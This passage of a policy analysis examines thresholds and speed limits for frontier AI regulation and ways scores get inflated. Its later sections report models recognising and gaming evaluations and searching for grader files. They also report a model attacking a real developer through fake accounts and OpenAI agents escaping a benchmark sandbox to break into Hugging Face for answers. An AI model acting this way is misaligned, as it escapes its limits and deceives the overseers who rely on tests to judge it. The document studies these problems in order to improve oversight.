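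A capability test doesn't help with dangerous models that the first filter misses. Suppose developers release 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and the filter selects 30, including seven of the dangerous ones. A perfect capability test would exempt the 23 harmless models from further duties, but the other three dangerous models would never be tested. The first filter therefore needs a low threshold, and preferably a way to cover models below it. The AI Act has both, while SB 53 has neither.

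On 30 November 2026, the former Trump administration adviser David Sacks objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that the costs for smaller developers could give richer laboratories an advantage. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier took less than a tenth of 10^27 operations. The concern about cost is more serious, but it depends on what the rule requires. A developer that has just spent $14 million on a training run can probably afford to notify a regulator and run a standard set of tests. A month of expert red teaming is a much heavier burden, which supports LawAI's tiers.

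### A secret capability threshold

The US government has tried testing for dangerous capability directly. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser.

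A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order's section on this process cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence.

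The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it can miss a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking. A benchmark that tests hacking directly can identify such a model however little computing it took to train. But the developer learns whether the rule applies much later than with a compute threshold, because there has to be a model to test. The benchmark also covers only one kind of danger, so the rule could miss a model that gives expert help with biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking.

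The public knows very little about how the test works. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not say who had seen the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among what outsiders did not know, in *The Many Open Questions*.

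One reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers might train on them. Another is that a hard test of hacking may include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. It proposes that the government keep its red-teaming tests secret but publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability and updated over time, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review.

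Keeping the threshold and the whole procedure secret is harder to justify. Suppose a model becomes covered when it solves 60 of 100 tasks. Publishing that number would tell an attacker almost nothing. If it were secret, the NSA director could lower it to 40 to catch one company's model, and nobody outside would know. In September, Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that the framework could be hiding manipulation and corruption. As long as the framework stays secret, the government can't easily show that such allegations are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept the results of AI on faith in institutions when they could have verifiable evidence.

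A developer can do little about a wrong result. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If the benchmark's grader mislabelled five answers, the developer might never find out, and it couldn't use the order to demand a new test. A published scoring rule and independent retests would fix much of this, even for a classified benchmark, if the evaluators had security clearances.

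How much this matters depends on whether developers can refuse in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government's order to Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 gives companies some reason to believe this. Companies that believe it face something close to a licensing exam with an undisclosed pass mark. If companies do feel free to refuse, Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework leaves gaps whenever a major developer declines to take part. Chinese developers are the obvious example, since a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill.

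### Size, spending and users

Some rules test the company instead of the model. SB 53's revenue test is meant to protect startups. A California Assembly committee added it to an earlier version of the bill at $100 million, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. A laboratory funded by investors can train a very capable model before it sells anything. SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so it can miss a fast-growing company for many months.

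Spending is a closer measure of what a developer is building. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At the chip prices above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the single-model threshold would be stricter than the European line if all the money went on computing. Better chips increase the number of operations $5 million buys, and better algorithms get more capability from each operation, so increasingly capable models can be built for less than a fixed dollar threshold. Companies can also dispute which salaries and failed experiments count toward a model's cost. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 27 would combine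 spending and compute, covering developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

The number of users is a sensible trigger for rules about harms that grow with use, such as bad mental health advice to teenagers, but it comes too late for dangers that arise before release. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes the lawyer Goli Mahdavi on an incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents bypassed security controls and compromised outside infrastructure. The agents were part of OpenAI's research, so a rule based on customer numbers would not have covered them. User counts also fail for open models, because nobody knows how many people run downloaded copies.

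When a law combines two triggers, the models it covers depend heavily on whether it requires both triggers or either one. Suppose each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models and needlessly covers 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A law that requires both triggers misses 36% of the dangerous models and covers 1% of the harmless ones. A law that requires either misses 4% and covers 19%. SB 53 requires both high compute and high revenue for its full duties, which suits a legislature that mainly wants to spare small companies. For a first filter before further testing, requiring either trigger is usually better, as long as the first test is cheap.

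California may rely less on triggers in the future. In November 2026, the governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These standards would solve the problem of missed models for the most basic duties, but the state would still need a threshold for expensive ones.

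| Trigger | Dangerous models it tends to miss | Harmless models it tends to cover | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient models, and models that become dangerous with heavy computing at the time of use | Large models for narrow purposes, and more ordinary models every year | Before training, if it has planned the later stages too |
| Capability test | Models with dangers outside the test, or whose developers decline a voluntary test | Models near the threshold that pass it by chance | Once there is a model to test |
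| Company revenue | Strong models from new or investor-funded companies | Weak models from large companies | At the end of the previous year |
| Spending | Strong models that were cheap to train | Expensive failures | During the year, as costs add up |
| Number of users | Models in internal use, and downloaded copies | Popular products with limited abilities | After release |
| Designation by officials | Models that officials overlook or understand too late | Models that officials misjudge | When the decision arrives |

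## Measuring progress in order to limit its speed

A trigger only has to determine which models are covered, but a limit on the speed of development needs a measure that means the same thing from year to year and still counts progress when developers change how they train models. In a public debate over one such measure, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December.

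### What pretraining loss measures

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss uses only the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4, or 1.15. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

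OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. According to an OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a staff discussion, the company knows this code is not public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40% and the later model 47%. That seems a small change for a large difference in ability, and the formula does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

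The measure still has advantages. Lorica notes that it has kept registering progress even as models became too capable for many benchmarks. It also captures efficiency gains, which a count of training operations misses.

### The proposal and its four difficulties

Pachocki sees training a language model as training a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. On this view, better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Pachocki also expects the main methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to detect more often that they are being tested.

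One reason to tie a limit to loss instead of a list of dangerous abilities is that people can't write tests for abilities they haven't thought of. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would let developers cross the first in a series of limits is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki's post names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

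- Developers' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that tell anyone what to do.
- It does not count advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows its floor.

The loss has a floor because no model can predict everything a programmer will type. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss that could still be removed if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. A regulator can't tell from the loss alone which has happened.

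Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are not very worried about comparing companies' results, since a third party could build a shared dataset. That seems right if the score is measured per character instead of per token. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable for now, because each company tests on its own code. But if one company divides the same text into 30% more tokens, an equal improvement will look smaller per token, so comparing percentage changes is safer.

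### How fast loss has been falling

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

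The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the analysis should have first considered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining. The break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

The published figures give this some support. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. The slow early line therefore averages a steep drop and a long stall. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is two to three times that, which is still a large acceleration but much less than sevenfold. The explanation matters for policy because a speed-up from a backlog of unused ideas ends when the backlog runs out, while one from AI doing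 the research might not.

There are also doubts about the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens raise the loss per token, so part of the stall could be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

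Capability indexes, which combine results on many benchmarks, do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures differ because some models use additional output tokens better than others. Loss does not measure that skill, because it scores one prediction at a time, while a finished model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

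### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to loss as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as oaoage reproduces them, set loss beside Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
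| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress came from training after pretraining. A limit on loss would have slowed progress very little in those years. It would do more now that loss is falling quickly again, but a developer that hit the limit could go back to improving its models through later training.

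It is uncertain how far that would get it. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from this kind of training than from pretraining. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came despite that inefficiency, though further gains may be expensive because of it. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

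Kaplan's second objection, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), is that a developer could change its training method to make loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside.

The third objection is that restricting only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic rewards), and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections because the restriction could make the remaining progress more dangerous, whereas a limit that was only incomplete would still slow some progress.

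Loss could still be one measure among several, as Pachocki proposed. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Hidden ability and stored-up progress

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers agree not to train models with lower loss for at least a few months. They show that a developer could easily cheat, for example with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite. It would comply with any limit on loss but could still be extremely capable.

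An auditor would notice that at once, but might miss a milder version. Suppose a developer makes a model assign a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens then has a loss of about 10, which raises the average by about 0.09, so a true loss of 0.76 is measured as 0.85. Auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops suddenly. Cases with an innocent explanation are harder to judge. A developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or use data that happens to make it worse at the test text, and Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

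Larsen and colleagues also worry about "overhang", meaning progress that builds up unused. A limit on loss stops a company from training a better model, but its researchers can keep finding better methods. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, a company that waits a year can resume training with the equivalent of six times as much computing power. Someone could also steal the methods and use them without waiting. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods.

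They still favour the proposal, though they consider others better. In their view, an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the delay, and people can improve a first standard as they find its gaps. They add the condition that an outside party judge compliance, which Pachocki's post did not include.

### Capability indexes and task length

A capability index avoids Kaplan's first objection because it scores the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on the method of Ho and colleagues. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that

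expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared only if other models connect their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch has to fix both by convention.

With a = 0.1, a model at 140 scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 140, and a model at 150 scores 73%. On a benchmark of difficulty 110, they score 95% and 98%, a gap that a few badly written questions could hide. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and it measures only what those benchmarks test. If most new ones test mathematics and programming, a developer could make its models much more persuasive without raising their index scores much.

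The speed of progress is harder to read from an index than the level reached. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist notes that the Epoch index for the best available models started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. When the data are split by company, only OpenAI's models show that acceleration. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. An observer who treats both accelerations as industry-wide might expect progress at four times the original speed, although each company had sped up only once. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came later because large-scale reinforcement learning reached it later, whereas others credit AI agents that help with the research.

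The measured speed of progress also depends on which models are included and how the trend line is fitted. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's plot of Anthropic's internal index, which shows a recent rise of 29 points a year. The same data fit quite well if one assumes a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A legal speed limit would have to specify in advance which models count and how to fit the line.

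METR's own measure expresses ability as a length of time. METR times skilled people as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is easier to explain to a legislator than 149 points, and a limit could read "no model that completes half of all month-long tasks".

The length of the longest tasks limits what the tests can measure. If those tasks take people 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them, the task length at which it would complete 50% lies beyond the data. The estimate is 47 hours if success falls steeply with task length and 177 hours if it falls slowly, and both curves could fit the shorter tasks about equally well. Longer tasks would fix this, but someone has to pay people to spend weeks on each one. METR acknowledged in the title of its November 2026 capability update, which Techkoll cites, that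 the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Measuring the research itself

Kaplan worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human oversight. The most direct measure of that danger is how much AI contributes to AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model does more research, which produces a more capable model. Davidson writes that a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic, taken at face value, shows AI already speeding up research much more than he had expected.

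The "share of research done by AI" can be misleading, however. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that work, finishing it instantly. They still need 55% of the original time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. The speedup is smaller if experiments have to wait for chips. A regulator should therefore ask how much faster projects finish, although nobody can observe how long they would have taken without AI. Staff surveys can supply estimates, but employees may guess badly, or guess low if a high answer would slow their work.

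The share of computing used for research is much easier to check, because companies already track how their chips are used. A cap on that share is a crude limit, though. If a company doubles its total computing, a 40% cap allows it twice as much research as before. A company with many customers also gets a larger allowance than a small rival, however risky its research is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has expressed doubts about such fractional caps. But a cap takes effect at once, without anyone having to agree on how capable a model is.

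### Speed limits in draft laws

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its recent rate, it would drop by 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76.

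California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would take effect sooner. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of the state's attorney general. According to Lifland and colleagues, it would place two limits on the largest developers from 1 April 2027. One caps the percentage of computing that they may use for research and development on advanced AI, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other is a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights (its internal numbers). During that time the developer can test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but can't use it to automate AI research or improve its training methods.

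The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. If models improve by 29 index points a year, a six-month wait would leave a company's researchers working with a model about 15 points behind its newest. The waiting period should therefore matter more as AI takes over more of the research, while the cap would slow progress immediately.

Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between safety research and other work (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Lifland and colleagues add that the reports would cover model capabilities and staff surveys on how much AI helps. From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according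 to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the office would adjust the caps every quarter. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, could interfere with these rules. Newsweek reports that it would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

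Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms of it more credible. Their main criticism is that both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with a new model just under that threshold, and they think such a model can probably already outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months.

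How much damage the exemption for small models would do depends on how fast training is becoming more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations can match one trained six months earlier with about 2.4 × 10^25. To match one trained with 10^26, efficiency would have to improve a hundredfold a year. The exemption may therefore do less damage at first than Lifland and colleagues fear, unless the recent fall in loss means that efficiency is now improving much faster than sixfold a year. The damage would still grow every year, and a company could speed this up by training the small model on a large one's answers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

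They also object that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips. The old chips are equally fast at high-precision and low-precision arithmetic. The new ones are no faster at high precision but twice as fast at low precision. The company runs research on the old chips and serves customers on the new ones. Research takes 50% of its computing if it counts high-precision operations, but 33% if it counts each chip at its fastest. If research is capped at 40%, the company can comply just by choosing the second method. Companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to do this, so the rule is also unfair to those with only one kind. The state could prevent this by publishing one conversion rate for each type of chip.

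Somebody would still have to check the reports. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as requiring independent verification only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and as giving the regulator no power to audit before then.

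## How developers and models raise a score without earning it

A company can raise a score without reporting any false numbers, so an auditor with access to all of its records could still be misled. The company can train a model on the test, or test many models and publish only the best result. A model can also raise its own score by behaving better when it recognises a test, or by cheating on it, even if nobody at the company wants this.

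### Test questions in the training data

Test questions often contaminate training data by accident. Researchers publish a benchmark, people discuss it online, and a developer collects the discussion along with the rest of the web. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into the training set. The report on Meta's Llama 2 identified similar contamination.

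A partial leak of test questions into the training data can raise a score noticeably. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can answer 60% of such questions when it hasn't seen them before. If 100 of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it scores 67%. Nobody can tell from the 67% alone whether the model is better or has seen some of the answers. The developer can search its data for the questions, but a search for the exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases.

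Contamination shows up as a drop in score on new questions of the same kind. In this example, the model would score about 60% on 500 new questions, and chance alone would produce a drop of seven points or more only about once in 100 times. The new questions might be harder, so the evaluator should also give both sets to a model whose training ended before anyone published the old questions. If that model's score also drops by seven points, the drop is due to harder questions.

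### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, has no fixed questions to leak. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The media, the industry and academics came to treat the ranking as the standard way to compare chatbots, and the German proposal for AI safety prizes also relies on it.

The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired contests into a measure of strength. On the Arena's scale,

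probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points about 52%. The method gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one and, like the Epoch index, can compare models that were never tested against each other. But it assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of that model's performance, which isn't true if a company can see several scores and discard the low ones.

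### The best of 27

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some providers test several unreleased models at once under false names and publish only the score they liked. Their data covered two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some providers knew about the option.

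Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the operators about how rarely its model appeared. They disclose this, and their most useful evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in internal tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

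The 17-point gap between the identical copies was luck. Judging by the published margins of error, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two scores that uncertain differ by 12 points on average. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve lies on average two standard deviations above the middle, so a company that submitted 27 equally good variants could expect to publish a score about 22 points too high. (The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. In one place they put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, and in another at about 50 points from 20.)

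Picking the best variant is partly sensible product development, because real variants differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner will then score about 46 points above the average variant, and 35 of those points will be real, so voters will prefer that model. But its published score will be 11 points too high, and a rival that could submit only one model gets none of the 46 points.

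Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing. They mainly want to stop providers from withdrawing scores. They also want a public limit on private variants (three at a time, for example), fair rules for how often each model appears and which ones the Arena removes, and a full list of removals. The Arena published a policy in December 2024 that promised to show models at consistent rates. They believe it did so partly in response to their questions, but they continued to see large differences in those rates afterward.

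A public body can recognize this kind of selection by a score that falls when the winner is tested again. If an operator discarded the votes that a company used to choose its model and ranked the model on new votes, the 11 points of luck would disappear on average. The public body should also ask how many variants the company submitted and check that customers get the winning model, which the Arena did not guarantee.

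### Training for the voters

Private variants also gave companies more data. A provider that runs its own model can record every request the Arena sends it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%.

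To measure how much Arena data helps a model, researchers trained several versions on the same total number of examples but varied the share that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions whose results closely follow the Arena's. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

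Training on what users ask is not cheating in itself, and it might help a company serve customers who resemble Arena voters. But the higher rank can mislead people who take it as evidence that the model is better in general. The sign of this problem is a large gain on one test with little or no gain on other tests of the same quality. Issues in Science and Technology lists other warning signs, including scores that suddenly approach the maximum and leading models whose results become hard to tell apart. These are weaker evidence of gaming because they also appear when real improvement has made a test too easy.

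### Products that detect the test

A company can even build a product that behaves differently during a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had done this with its diesel cars, using software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Repeating the official test would have given the same good result every time. A regulator can detect such software only by measuring emissions outside the laboratory and comparing the results with those from the official test.

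An AI company could copy Volkswagen by routing requests from the regulator's account to a more cautious version of the model. The regulator could catch this quite cheaply by buying access as an ordinary customer, asking the same questions and comparing the answers. But that check fails if the model detects from the questions themselves that it is being tested, because they look like a test whoever sends them.

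Such a device can arise without anyone building it on purpose. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to replicate faster, the researcher, Ofria, tested each new organism in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria disguised the test, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time.

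### Evaluation awareness

Language models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model after reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

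Evaluators who count only how often a model writes that it is being tested can conclude that its awareness of tests is falling when it is rising. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the newer model disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

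AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents newer results. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of the episodes whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

The 96% figure is alarming, but it measures how often the model considered whether it was being tested, not how often it concluded that it was. A model that also considered this in 96% of real tasks would have no way of behaving better only in tests. Even a model that could tell tests from real tasks perfectly might still behave the same in both. To know whether a test result holds outside the test, a regulator has to know how much the model's behaviour changes when it concludes that it is being tested.

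Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, those choices changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

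Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being evaluated are more informative. Hobbhahn reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it had the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler method that any regulator could copy. On a task that tempts a model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

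peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single artificial task. The result also doesn't reveal how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use. The 34% came from a test as well, and if the model suspected a test in some of those runs without being told, its rate in real use could be higher.

Evaluation awareness can make a long test much less informative than it looks. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If such a model recognises 80% of a regulator's 3,000 trials and never fails, only the other 600 are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, the regulator can then conclude that the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.5%, not 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take five times as many trials, again with no failures.

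This uncertainty has already caused a disagreement about real results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 targeted a real developer who had no part in the test. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree on why newer models behaved better. The models could have been trained better, or they could have known they were being tested.

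In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give good reasons not to let evaluation awareness excuse bad behaviour, even if a developer argues that the model knew nobody would get hurt. In simulated versions of the July test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. A regulator should give less weight to good behaviour under the same belief.

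One sign of this kind of gaming is that a model behaves differently when the same task looks more or less like a test. To check for this, a public body can run each task with and without a line saying it is a test, or compare test results with a sample of real use. It can also require the developer to report the difference along with the score.

### The ExploitGym incident

Agents can also try to obtain the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. An agent solves an ExploitGym task by retrieving a hidden answer. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, where they looked for solutions to the benchmark and details of how it was scored. OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the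 break-in. According to Hochberg, who used OpenAI's report and an outside investigation, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board and about 700 joined the attack.

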